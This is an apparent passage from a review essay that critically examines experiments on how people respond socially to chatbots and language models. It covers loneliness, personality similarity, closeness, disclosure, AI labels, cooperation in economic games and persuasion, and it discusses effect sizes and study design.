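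Tian and Qiu (2026), in *Positive emotional responses to anthropomorphic virtual learning assistants among university students*, found a clearer role for loneliness, but they tested whether a social cue has more effect on lonely people, whereas Guingrich and Graziano compared how lonely and less lonely people saw the same chatbot. In one experiment, 224 Chinese students saw a learning assistant that either addressed them warmly in the first person or told them impersonally to complete their task. On a five-point scale, the warm wording raised positive emotion by 1.76 points among lonelier students (one standard deviation above average loneliness) and by 0.50 points among less lonely ones (one standard deviation below). In another experiment with 270 students, a cheerful face and moving limbs on an animated crown raised positive emotion by 0.83 points among lonelier students and 0.31 points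 among less lonely ones.

These results are weaker evidence about chatbots than they appear. The students looked at preset screens instead of having a live conversation. The warm assistant also told them they would do even better than the day before, while the impersonal one offered no encouragement, so lonely students may have responded to the encouragement rather than the human style. The effects are also surprisingly large. In an earlier experiment in the same series, human-like wording raised positive emotion by 2.28 standard deviations, more than six times the average effect of social cues on responses to text chatbots. Students may have guessed that the cheerful message was meant to improve their mood and reported their mood accordingly.

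Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis found no participant characteristic that reliably changed the gap between responses to humans and to machines. Loneliness or experience could still affect how people respond to social cues, because a lonely user might respond more warmly to both humans and chatbots, leaving the gap unchanged. Meta-analyses also usually have only summary figures for each sample, such as the average age or the share of women, so they can miss differences between lonely and sociable people if every study includes a similar mix of them. Still, designers and regulators have little basis for assuming that only one group of users treats machines as people.

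### Separating novelty from fluency

A better experiment would assign experience at random. Researchers could recruit adults of different ages who have hardly used chatbots, and have half of them talk to one every day for eight weeks. The others would play a daily word game, as in Guingrich and Graziano's study, so that both groups would get used to taking part in research. On the test day, everyone would use the same chatbot, so the technology would be equally old for both groups. Random assignment would balance their ages and technical knowledge.

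In the test, researchers would give half of each group replies in warm, personal language and the other half the same content in neutral language. They would measure people's ratings and also something people do, such as how much tedious work they volunteer to do for the chatbot. If the warm wording had less effect on people with eight weeks' experience, novelty would be a good explanation.

The researchers would run the experiment with both a language model and a scripted chatbot on the same topics to separate the effects of novelty from those of fluency. They would have to keep the language model's version fixed and its memory off during the study, so that only the users changed. Afterwards, the experienced users would switch to an unfamiliar chatbot of the same kind, with a new name and style.

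| What drives the social response | Scripted chatbot after eight weeks | Language model after eight weeks | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the individual chatbot | Weaker | Weaker | Recovers |
| Novelty of chatbots in general | Weaker | Weaker | Stays weak |
| Users have not yet found its limits | Weaker | Little change | Recovers briefly with the scripted chatbot |
| Fluency itself | Weak throughout | Strong throughout | Little change |

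Such an experiment would need many participants, because a change in an effect is harder to detect than the effect itself. For each type of chatbot there are four groups: experienced or inexperienced users, with warm or neutral wording. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a change of δ standard deviations in the effect of the wording, is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2 \times 2.8}{\delta}\right)^2$$

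where 2.8 is 1.96 + 0.84, as in the calculation for the politeness experiment. Suppose that warm wording has an effect of 0.36 on new users, the average for social cues in text chatbots. If eight weeks' experience removed the effect completely, the researchers would need about 240 people per group, or more than 1,900 for both types of chatbot. If it only halved the effect, they would need more than 7,700.

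The same approach would work for technical knowledge. Researchers could give a random half of the participants a short course on how language models produce text, and give the rest a course of the same length on another subject. To study generational differences, they would have to keep a working copy of the model and repeat the test in ten or twenty years with two new groups. One group would be the age the original participants were when they took the test. The other would be from the same generation as the original participants but would not have taken the test before.

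## Liking, closeness and disclosure with language models

People tend to like others who resemble them, and in the 1990s Nass and his colleagues reported that people also prefer computers with personalities like their own. Those computers could express a personality only through a few prepared phrases, whereas a language model can maintain one throughout an open conversation and, when a user shares something personal, share something personal in return. If fluent language strengthens people's social responses to machines, people should like language models more than those earlier computers, feel closer to them and disclose more about themselves.

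### A personality like one's own

In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) used very few cues to give computers a dominant or submissive personality. They tested 48 people and concluded that people respond to such a personality as they would to a similar one in a human. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) lists later studies consistent with this conclusion. For example, Nass and Lee found a similar preference with synthetic speech in 2001. In 2023, Jin and Eastin found that extroverts enjoyed a scripted sales chatbot more when it replied quickly and greeted them with "Hi there!" instead of "Hello".

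Castiello and colleagues then tested the idea on language models, telling participants that they would be talking to AI chatbots. In their preregistered third experiment, 100 people filled in a questionnaire on five broad personality traits. Each person then had a written conversation with a version of GPT-4.1 instructed to copy their scores, and another with a version given the opposite scores. Afterwards they rated six statements about each version, such as "I enjoyed our conversation". They felt more affiliation with the version that copied them (d = 0.57, 95% interval 0.36 to 0.78), and 64% preferred it. Since everyone rated both versions, this d divides the average difference in ratings by how much that difference varied between people, so it isn't directly comparable with a d from two separate groups.

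The copying model was also more pleasant than the other model, writing more positive messages (d = 1) and fewer negative ones (d = 0.74). The design makes this likely, because the opposite of someone who describes themselves as friendly and calm is hostile and anxious. More agreeable participants preferred their copy more strongly, as we would expect if everyone liked the more agreeable model. If only similarity mattered, disagreeable participants should have liked their copy as much as agreeable participants liked theirs.

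Castiello and colleagues also found that the preference grew with the distance between the two personalities. That doesn't remove the problem. They scored each trait from -2 to 2 and reversed the sign to get the opposite personality, so the distance for a person with trait scores $m_i$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(m_i-(-m_i)\right)^2 = 4\sum_{i=1}^{5}m_i^2$$

This measures only how extreme a person's own scores are. A very agreeable participant gets a very disagreeable opposite, and may dislike it for being disagreeable.

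The first two experiments deal with this better, because all participants talked to the same two models. In the first, 89 people talked to an anxious and a calm version of GPT-4. They generally preferred the calm one (0.61 against -0.20 on a scale from -2 to 2), but this preference was weaker among more anxious people. The reported correlation of 0.22 doesn't match its p-value of 0.009, which would need a correlation of about 0.27, but either would be modest. The correlation also doesn't show that anxious people liked the anxious model more than the calm one. In the second experiment, with 97 people, extroverts felt more affiliation with an extroverted model, but introverts showed no special liking for an introverted one.

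These experiments partly measured whether participants recognised similarity, rather than whether they liked the model. Two of the six statements were about whether the model was similar to or different from the participant, and in the second experiment the effect came mainly from feelings of similarity and difference. Participants were also told that the aim was to find out whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person. People who follow such an instruction are making a social judgement on request, which is weak evidence about whether they would make one mindlessly.

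A shared worry may increase liking more than a similar personality does. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o ask people about a career problem and then invent five characters who had been through something similar. Participants picked one and talked to it. A second group talked to a version that made brief, general remarks such as "I've felt that too", and a third to a version that did neither. Among the 170 people in the analysis, the characters received the highest rapport ratings, while the general remarks added little.

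But only the first group chose their partner, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that choosing may itself have raised the ratings. The characters also came with an account of how they had solved the problem, so participants may have valued the advice regardless of who seemed to give it.

### Closeness to a partner who never replied

Kleinert and colleagues used a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, an exercise designed to bring strangers close quickly. Each participant answered eight questions and read a partner's answer to each. Participants rated how close they felt from 1 to 9 by choosing among pictures of two circles that overlap to different degrees.

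When answers were labelled as human, the language model's answers in emotional conversations scored 4.48 for closeness, against 3.85 for people's answers (d of about 0.36). In small talk, people's answers scored higher (4.33 against 3.82), but the difference was not significant. The model's advantage is surprising because Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that people would feel closer to human partners, especially in emotional conversations.

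However, participants read answers that had been written in advance. PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote its answers in February 2024, after the researchers asked it to invent six students and answer as them. Six real students wrote the human answers in a laboratory. Short random delays made the exchange look live, but none of the answers were based on what a participant had written. So the model's advantage can't have come from adapting to the participant, as a live chatbot could.

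The comparison also uses only six sets of answers from each side, so one or two unusually reserved students could account for part of the gap. The closeness scores did not vary significantly between individual partners, which eases that concern somewhat. The researchers asked the real students to answer each question within 90 seconds, and the study does not show how a person would do if they were actively trying to make a friend.

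Kleinert and colleagues attribute the model's advantage to self-disclosure. They used software that counts words about the writer, emotions and social life, and the model's answers scored higher (38.0 against 32.3). Participants felt closer to partners with higher scores (correlation 0.24). Participants' own scores did not significantly predict closeness (0.12), although Kleinert and colleagues write in their discussion that they did. Reading a partner's disclosures therefore seems to have mattered more in this experiment than making one's own. The scores do not separate candour from writing style, and a memory that PaLM 2 made up counts the same as a real one.

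Both warmth and competence can make people feel closer to a model. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), closeness was 0.76 points higher for the warmest version of a model than for the least warm. It was 0.41 points higher for the most competent version than for the least competent, though the moderately competent version had a gain at least as large (0.51). Users who say they feel close to a chatbot may partly mean that it is good at helping them.

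### What people tell a chatbot

Moon found that people reveal more to a computer that has revealed something about itself, and Oh and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models. With the characters who shared the user's problem, users responded with a deep disclosure to 62% of the chatbot's own deep disclosures and 25% of its other messages. With the version that made only general remarks, the figures were 43% and 45%, so its disclosures made no apparent difference.

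This looks like reciprocity, but a character may talk about its own hardships when the conversation has already turned to hardship, and users would then disclose more anyway. The 25% is lower than the 38% for the plain chatbot, so part of the contrast comes from users being less open when the character was not confiding in them. These percentages do not show whether the characters led users to disclose more overall.

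Simpler cues can also make people more open. *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Schlögl, 2023) summarises an experiment in which people disclosed more to a chatbot with a photograph of a human than to one with a picture of a robot or a plain circle. In *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, people were more willing to give information to a text chatbot with a human-like conversational style than to one with a mechanical style. Both findings compare one chatbot design with another, so they don't show how disclosure to a chatbot compares with disclosure to a person.

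*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Ho and colleagues in which confiding in a chatbot had emotional and relational effects comparable to those of confiding in a person. Kwok, Ning and colleagues themselves studied how disclosure affects the model. They had another language model play the user and compared how four models answered equally personal messages after different earlier conversations.

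Models responded differently after more intimate disclosures, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of a situation. Most of these differences persisted several messages after the conversation returned to shallow topics. In live conversations, a model may therefore respond differently to users who open up than to those who don't. The fixed answers that Kleinert and colleagues used avoid this problem, although they are unlike real chat.

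### Human-like design across countries

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested how far human-like features change people's behaviour. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Participants chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects in their own language, knowing it was an AI.

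The researchers varied the chatbot's design and its sociability independently. In the more human-like design, the chatbot had a human name, used emoji and informal language, and varied the speed and length of its replies. Sociability meant how much warmth and empathy the chatbot showed, whether it asked friendly follow-up questions and whether it adapted to the user's style.

Human-like design raised ratings of how human-like the chatbot seemed by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Sociability raised them by 0.18 points, and the two together raised them by 0.39. The combined effect is about 0.32 standard deviations, close to the average effect of social cues in text chatbots.

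Making the chatbot more human-like did not lead people to trust it with more money. Participants received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number to the AI. The researchers tripled whatever they sent, and the AI then decided how much to give back. People sent practically the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. With about 600 people in each group, the 95% interval for d runs from about -0.11 to 0.12, which rules out even a conventionally small effect (0.2).

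Participants did write more to the most human-like version (d of about 0.25). Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that this was because that version itself wrote more. Matching the length of a partner's messages is a conversational convention, which people could follow without feeling closer to the partner.

The results also differed between countries. In Brazil, human-like features made people more likely to want to use the chatbot again, see it as a potential friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, a version that combined human-like design with low sociability had the opposite effects. It used emojis and slang but remained factual and task-oriented, so Japanese participants may have disliked the combination rather than human-likeness itself.

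These country results are exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country. Comparing three human-like versions with the plainest one on nine measures of engagement and trust in six countries would take 162 tests, and about eight would be significant by chance. The differences between Brazil and Japan are a good reason for another experiment, but they are not yet a reliable guide for designers.

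The researchers, who all worked at Google when they did the study, conclude that human-like design is not inherently risky. A short chat about food is a weak test of that conclusion, as they partly acknowledge. The ceiling problem also applies, since even the plainest version was fluent.

In an earlier study with 1,100 people from ten countries, the same team asked what had made GPT-4o seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether it understood their perspective, and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious to some degree when asked directly. Two human coders often disagreed about how to classify the answers, so the percentages are rough. Still, the contrast is large enough to suggest that rating questions can prompt ideas people would not otherwise have had.

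### Whether users take the model's perspective

Users may value a chatbot that understands their perspective, but do they also consider the chatbot's? Speakers often forget that a listener doesn't know everything they know. In research by Keysar, people who knew a remark was sarcastic tended to assume the listener would notice the sarcasm, even when the listener lacked the information to detect it.

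*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* describes a similar experiment with chatbots. In one of its six scenarios, a student asks a chatbot how long the cafeteria will be open. It tells her that she has another half hour, but she finds the doors locked and replies, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." In another version, the cafeteria is open and her thanks are sincere. The chatbot has no information about which of these happened, and a synthetic voice reads the remark neutrally in both.

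In the experiment, 327 German-speaking students judged whether the chatbot would take such remarks as sarcastic. They answered "yes" in 36% of cases when the events made the remark sarcastic, and in 1% when the events made it sincere. The chatbot received the same words in both versions, so participants must have relied on knowledge that it did not have. Experience with chatbots made no significant difference.

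The researchers see this as evidence that people treat language models socially, and argue that an inanimate object would not produce the effect. They did not test that claim or include a human listener for comparison. Someone who types "jaguar" into a search engine may also expect results about the animal because that is what they have in mind. The error is failing to consider what information the other side has, and people can make it without imagining a person there.

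Participants also made the error less often when they had to predict the chatbot's next reply. They chose one that fitted the sarcasm in only 18% of the sarcastic cases. Most expected Hannah's chatbot to tell her to enjoy her meal. Participants were judging recordings of other people's conversations, so the experiment does not show whether users leave out necessary information when they talk to a chatbot themselves.

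### What an AI label takes away

In their second experiment, Kleinert and colleagues compared people who believed they were reading a human's answers to emotional questions with people who believed an AI had written them. Under both labels, some of the answers came from PaLM 2 and some from students. Closeness at the end averaged 3.72 with the AI label and 4.17 with the human label (d of about 0.25).

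Participants also put less effort into their answers when they thought they were dealing with an AI, averaging 182 words against 198. This difference is also a d of about 0.25, less than half the gap in comment length that Shechtman and Horowitz found. But their students were discussing a survival problem instead of answering personal questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the gap has shrunk since 2003. The proportion of personal words in participants' answers was the same under both labels.

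More than half of the gap in closeness between the human and AI labels seems to have existed before the emotional questions began. Participants first rated closeness after three introductory questions about things like their name and where they lived. From then until the end, closeness rose by 1.21 points with the human label and 1.03 with the AI label. These gains differ by 0.18 points, so about 0.27 of the final 0.45-point gap already existed at the first rating.

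Closeness to a partner labeled as an AI grew about 85% as much as closeness to one labeled as human, though the margin of error is wide enough that the true gains could be equal. Some of the growth under both labels may be a demand effect, since people rated their closeness before and after a getting-acquainted exercise. The gap did not narrow as the conversation went on, which is slight evidence against Nass and Moon's view that a label is only a brief reminder.

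The paper's title states that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The averages fit this claim, since the model's answers produced 0.63 points more closeness than the human answers under the human label, but only about 0.05 more under the AI label. However, the difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The AI label clearly lowered closeness overall, but it is much less clear that it cancelled the model's advantage.

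Telling people that a chatbot is human may change how they respond to it, even if they doubt the claim. In *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, Dolan (2025) describes an experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues in which 22 people each talked to two identical scripted chatbots. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called "Sam". Participants wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots.

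Laban attributes this to the introduction rather than to a belief that Sam was human. If he is right, it is a good example of a mindless response. But a participant who was unsure whether Sam was human, and thought a researcher might be reading, had a reason to answer more fully. The name and the label changed together, so it is also unclear which mattered. Not all the results favoured Sam, since participants expressed stronger emotions to D12 and rated it as slightly friendlier. With 22 people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences above about d = 0.6, so it needs repeating with more people.

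The table compares the effects of the AI label with the effects of changing the replies themselves. All figures are approximate values of d, and a negative value means the AI label reduced the response.

| Response | More personal or human-like replies | AI label instead of human label |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.36 (model's emotional answers compared with people's) | -0.25 |
| Amount the user writes | 0.25 (most compared with least human-like GPT-4o) | -0.25 |
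| Personal words in the user's answers | 0.32 (model's emotional answers compared with people's) | 0.02 |
| Money entrusted to the partner | 0.00 (most compared with least human-like GPT-4o) | No usable result |

There is no usable result for money because Kleinert and colleagues left it out of their analysis after nearly half of their participants sent their partner the maximum amount. The figures for closeness and personal words in the middle column come from people who believed their partner was human, and may be smaller for an openly labelled chatbot. No one has tested whether a label changes people's preference for a model that resembles them, since Castiello and colleagues told all their participants they were talking to an AI.

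These experiments measure only the effects of warmth, personal content and human-like style in models that are already fluent. They suggest that a fluent model can make people feel closer to it and, to a lesser extent, open up more, but has little effect on how much money they entrust to it. An AI label removes some of this closeness and shortens people's replies by about 8%. Participants interacted with a stranger in a single session, so the experiments cannot show whether closeness would develop into lasting attachment.

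## Fairness, cooperation and guilt towards language models

Economic games are a demanding test of CASA because whatever participants give to their partner comes out of their own earnings. A social response shows up in the results only if it is strong enough to outweigh self-interest. Other measures require much less of participants, who can tell a researcher that they feel close to a chatbot without giving anything up, or write it a longer reply in a few extra seconds.

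In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject it, and then neither gets anything. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used the trust game to see how much money people would entrust to GPT-4o. In Dvorak and colleagues' version, both players start with 5 points and the sender can give up 2, which become 6 for the recipient, who can return any part of them. If the recipient returns 3 points, the sender ends with 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 and the recipient with 5 + 6 − 3 = 8. If the recipient returns nothing, they end with 3 and 11. The sender cannot reward or punish the recipient afterwards, so a recipient who returns points does so at a loss.

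### When ChatGPT decides for someone else

Of the 3,552 people in that study, 2,905 played the games, and the other 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from people's. In some cases, an early version of ChatGPT decided for one of the two players, who still received the money. The other player said in advance what they would do if the person decided and if ChatGPT decided.

Participants also played three other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the stag hunt, cooperating earns the most, but only if the other player cooperates too. In the coordination game, players earn more if they name the same planet.

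| Decision | Person decides | ChatGPT decides | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends money in the trust game | 74% | 62% | 0.26 |
| Points returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 | 0.14 |
| Ultimatum offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 | 0.20 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% | 0.14 |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% | 0.14 |
| Names the most common planet | 69% | 60% | 0.19 |

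All these differences are statistically significant, but they are small, and some have little to do with social treatment. Naming Earth instead of Saturn, for example, is neither kind nor unkind. People probably found ChatGPT's choice harder to guess, and it did rarely name the most commonly chosen planet. Sending ChatGPT less money may also have been sensible, since it returned little. The amount people returned is a better measure of fairness, because they already had the money and did not need to predict what ChatGPT would do. They returned about 8% less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them.

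Participants answered for both cases side by side, which may have led them to think their answers should differ. Real money was at stake, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but an experiment in which each person saw only one case would be more convincing. Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since nearly half of the participants had used ChatGPT and their experience made no significant difference.

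Other participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT had made the decision, and they behaved as if they were dealing with a person. They scored 0.71 on an index of how far choices raised the players' payoffs, compared with 0.69 for decisions towards a known human and 0.65 towards a known AI. They expected others to use ChatGPT, and they handed over 41% of their own decisions to it. If they had weighted the two possibilities by that figure, they would have scored about 0.59 × 0.69 + 0.41 × 0.65 ≈ 0.67. People seem to have become less cooperative only when they knew that an AI was involved.

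### The machine or the person behind it

In these games, a person who returned less money took it from another participant, not from ChatGPT. In one version, the computer decided at random whether ChatGPT would take over, so the other participant had not chosen to use it. The results therefore show that people treat another person slightly worse when a machine acts on that person's behalf, but not how they treat a machine that has only its own score at stake.

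One explanation is that there was less kindness to return. A person who sends you money has taken a risk for you, but if ChatGPT made that decision for them, they did nothing, so returning less may follow an ordinary human rule about gratitude. However, the researchers' index of reciprocity was almost the same towards people (0.63) and ChatGPT (0.62), which counts against this explanation. Participants also said they cared less about equality when an AI made the other person's decision.

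Researchers call people's lower cooperation with machines than with humans the "machine penalty". *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes research by Karpus and colleagues (2021) in which people expected an AI to cooperate as much as a human would, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Distrust therefore cannot explain the difference. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites similar findings on guilt by De Melo and colleagues from 2016, before modern language models existed.

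It is not obvious that people should feel guilty about taking points from a program. Someone who shares money with a stranger but gives a program nothing may be following the same rule in both cases, to avoid harming anyone who can be harmed. That would count against the claim that people treat machines as humans, but it would not be a moral failing. But if the program represents a person, giving it nothing leaves that person worse off.

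This may be why the gaps in Dvorak and colleagues' games are much smaller than the pooled gap of 0.65 in acts that benefit a partner, though the studies differ in many other ways. A direct test would use three partners: a person, a language model playing for a person, and a language model whose winnings go back to the experimenter. If people gave the first two equal amounts and the third much less, that would mean they care about who gets the money, not who decides.

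### What people think a model should offer

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) tested whether people apply different norms to a model that acts for someone. In two experiments, 2,658 participants rated how socially appropriate various decisions were. They earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one in their group, which gave them a reason to report what they thought other people approved of.

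In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate it was to split £10 in each of eleven ways in the dictator game. One group learned that a person had made the split, and a second group learned that the person had left it to a language model. Both groups rated an equal split the most appropriate, but the second group gave lower ratings to eight of the eleven splits, from giving away nothing to giving away £7. On a scale from −1 to 1, the difference was largest for giving away £4 (0.21) and £5 (0.20).

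Niszczota and Antoniou see this mainly as an aversion to ungenerous machines, since the drop was larger on average for splits that favoured the divider. But the rating of £5, an exactly fair offer, fell about as much as that of any selfish split. Participants may have disapproved of delegating the decision to anyone, human or machine. No group rated a person who had delegated it to another person, so the experiment cannot show whether participants objected to machines or to delegation.

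The second experiment asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They thought it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than one from a person. Rejecting a generous offer, of six or more out of ten, was more acceptable if a model had made it, by 0.12 to 0.17 points. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people object to a model giving away too much of its user's money. But rejecting the offer leaves the user with nothing, so it does not protect that money. Participants also accepted a model as an enforcer, judging its rejections no differently from a person's.

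These norms differ from those found with simpler machines. In a 2003 experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, people reacted more strongly to low offers from humans than from computers, perhaps because a computer cannot mean to insult anyone. A low offer from a model acting for someone may offend more because it looks like that person is avoiding blame. If so, people resent the human, and their resentment is little evidence of whether they treat the model as a social actor.

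### Kindness to the machine itself

*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) describes an experiment in which 244 people each labelled twenty pictures with a chatbot's help. The chatbot was right about the first twelve pictures and wrong about the last eight. It then apologised and blamed its working conditions, including dust, poor cooling and long hours. Participants knew it was an AI. The researchers varied whether it was called "Jamie" or "AI-Bot-002", whether it expressed feelings such as sadness and self-blame, and whether it used emojis. Most of its text was scripted, but GPT-4 wrote the greeting and the first response to each message.

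Emotional language made participants more willing to help the chatbot with future mistakes (4.11 against 3.76 on a five-point scale, d ≈ 0.34). They also comforted the chatbot more when it used emotional language (d ≈ 0.5). Emojis increased comforting by about as much but had no detectable effect on willingness to help. One participant wrote that it "seems cruel not to comfort it", while another said that the chatbot was not alive and did not need comforting.

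Participants comforted the chatbot only mildly. The researchers scored replies from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 meant no emotional support and 4 to 6 meant limited support. Converted back from the logarithms used in the analysis, the typical score was about 3.0 with emotional language and 2.2 without it. The scale also favoured the emotional chatbot, because a reply could score well only by acknowledging the chatbot's feelings, and the plain version expressed hardly any. Participants gave up nothing by helping, since they only had to say they were willing.

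The "social mindfulness" task tests whether people will make a small sacrifice for a partner. Participants choose one of three objects, such as two blue pens and a black one, before the partner chooses. Taking a blue pen is considerate because it leaves the partner a choice of colours. In *One size fits all*, Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) lent 32 people a small robot called Cozmo for three days. By the third day participants saw Cozmo as more human-like, but they were no more considerate when it was to choose next than when nobody was. With so few people, the study could have missed a small effect.

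The task was also a poor test, because a robot has no use for a mug. In a second study, Nientimp and colleagues used objects that people had rated as about equally useful to humans and robots, such as USB keys and cable organisers. This time, 200 students did make considerate choices, about as often for a robot as for a human. Describing the human partner's thoughts and feelings increased these choices from 2.6% to 11.3% above the students' ordinary colour preferences. For the robot, the same kind of description made almost no difference (6.8% and 7.0%).

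Nientimp and colleagues conclude that people are less considerate towards robots than towards humans, but the second study doesn't clearly support that. It does suggest people can consider a robot's needs without seeing it as more human. However, the students only imagined taking the objects, and few people would mind missing out on their favourite colour of USB key. There is some evidence that people will make bigger sacrifices for robots. The same paper cites research by Wieringa and colleagues in which people who thought a robot had a mind were willing to do dull tasks to protect it from harassment.

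### Does better conversation narrow the gap?

If fluent language makes people feel that they owe a machine something, a language model should do better than a silent program in these games. In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 people chat with their partner before a prisoner's dilemma. Each game was a one-off, so cooperating could not earn a reward later. The researchers instructed one version of the model to be selfish, another to help its partner, and a third to be fair while slightly favouring itself. The fair version did as well as a human at getting people to cooperate, even when they knew it was a machine.

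Fluency did not explain the differences in how much people cooperated. All three versions of the model (selfish, helpful and fair) promised to cooperate in over 99% of cases, and participants generally rated their messages about as good as people's or better. Yet people cooperated much less with the selfish version than with a human (d = 0.97), and also less with the helpful version (d = 0.52), although it almost always cooperated. People and the fair version agreed to cooperate more often than pairs of humans did, but people broke these agreements more often than agreements with another human. The extra agreements may have hidden a weaker sense of obligation towards the model.

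Anwar and Georgalos found that people cooperated more with GPT-5.2 than with other people. Their 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. With GPT-5.2, people cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not chat with it, 84% when they could chat once at the start, and 85% when they could chat before every round. When they could chat before every round with a human partner instead, they cooperated about 8 percentage points less, a borderline statistically significant difference.

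But in this game it paid to cooperate. Each player earned 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected, and someone who defected against a cooperator earned 37. GPT-5.2 usually began by cooperating and then copied its partner's last move. Over an average game of five rounds, the participant could therefore expect:

$$\text{always cooperate: } 5 \times 30 = 150 \qquad \text{always defect: } 37 + 4 \times 17 = 105$$

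At 8 pence a point, cooperating was worth £12.00 and defecting £8.40. A purely selfish player who understood the model would have cooperated too, and the chat was a quick way to learn what it would do. Participants' messages to the model contained more reasoning about payoffs than their messages to other people, which fits a selfish motive.

The study also can't show whether chatting closed a gap between cooperation with the model and cooperation with people, because no human pairs played without talking. The groups that chatted with the model were at one university, while the silent group and the human pairs were at another. That difference probably can't explain a jump of 35 points, but it could explain a gap of 8.

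Simpler machines have produced similar results. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2018 study by Crandall and colleagues in which a program with prepared phrases roughly doubled mutual cooperation, to about the level of human pairs. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) reports an experiment from before ChatGPT in which 60% to 80% of people cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether it was a human or an AI. Cooperation seems to depend on the machine being able to propose a deal and stick to it, which doesn't require much fluency.

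The evidence that emotional language reduces the machine penalty is weaker still. Wang and colleagues note that earlier attempts to overcome the penalty by giving robots emotional displays were not enough. People did not entrust more money to GPT-4o when its style was warmer and more human-like. The erring chatbot did get sympathy by expressing sadness, but that experiment cannot show that emotion reduces the penalty, because participants did not have to give anything up and there was no human for comparison. To test this, researchers would have to vary only the warmth of a model's messages, include a human partner who uses the same words, and measure what people give up.

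### Liked more and owed less

Wang and colleagues' helpful model is the clearest example of the difference between warm feelings and obligation. Participants rated it more likeable, trustworthy and fair than human partners, but they cooperated with it less and broke more of their promises to it. They also thought it less intelligent. People might also exploit a human who cooperated unconditionally, and the experiment didn't test this. But from the ratings alone, a reader would have concluded that the model had overcome the machine penalty.

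According to the strong version of CASA, people apply the same social rules to machines as to each other. If so, liking and trusting a machine should affect behaviour in the same way as liking and trusting a person. In Wang and colleagues' data, people who found a human partner more trustworthy cooperated more. With the models, perceived intelligence and fairness significantly predicted cooperation, but trustworthiness did not. This suggests that people can form a social impression of a machine without accepting the obligations that usually come with it, although it is not a direct test of whether the links between perceptions and cooperation differ for humans and models. The threshold model can explain this result, because under that model deliberate responses depend more on the belief that a person is there.

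A defender of CASA could reply that money makes people stop and think, and Reeves and Nass always allowed that effortful thought can override a social response. If so, people who decide quickly should treat machines and humans more alike. Dvorak and colleagues' study provides weak evidence for this, since participants who took longer reduced payoffs more when ChatGPT was involved. But slower participants may differ in other ways, such as how well they understood the games, so a proper test would put a random half of the players under time pressure. Even if time pressure made people treat machines and humans more alike, CASA would predict equal treatment only when people have little time to consider what it costs them.

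## Whether social treatment makes chatbots persuasive

Changing one's mind costs no money and doesn't benefit the machine, unlike cooperating in a money game, so social feelings could affect opinions more than they affect generosity.

A chatbot could change minds by two routes. On the social route, users come to like and trust the chatbot as they might a friend, and accept its views partly for that reason. On the informational route, they change their minds because the chatbot gives them many relevant arguments, fitted to what they have just said. CASA helps explain chatbots' persuasive power only if the social route accounts for a good part of it.

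| Change to the conversation | If the social route matters most | If the informational route matters most |
|---|---|---|
| An AI label | Less persuasion, since labels reduce closeness | Little change |
| A warmer style | More persuasion | Little change |
| Weeks of contact | Influence grows with closeness | Influence levels off once the user has heard the best arguments |
| No evidence in the replies | Much of the effect remains | Little of the effect remains |

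The routes can also work together, because someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot will hear more of its arguments.

### A chatbot without facts

Conspiracy theories are a good subject for this test because many psychologists thought that people believed them for emotional reasons and that facts would not change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months.

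*Just the facts* tested eight versions of these conversations with 1,297 people. The model still reduced belief when it was concise, when participants had to debate it, and when the researchers told them it aimed to change their minds. It failed only when it had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. With about 160 people per version, the experiment could have missed an effect below roughly d = 0.3, so the model may still have persuaded people slightly without counterevidence. The model also wasn't told to be especially warm. But if GPT-4's ordinary conversational manner were enough to change these beliefs, the version without evidence should have had a clear effect.

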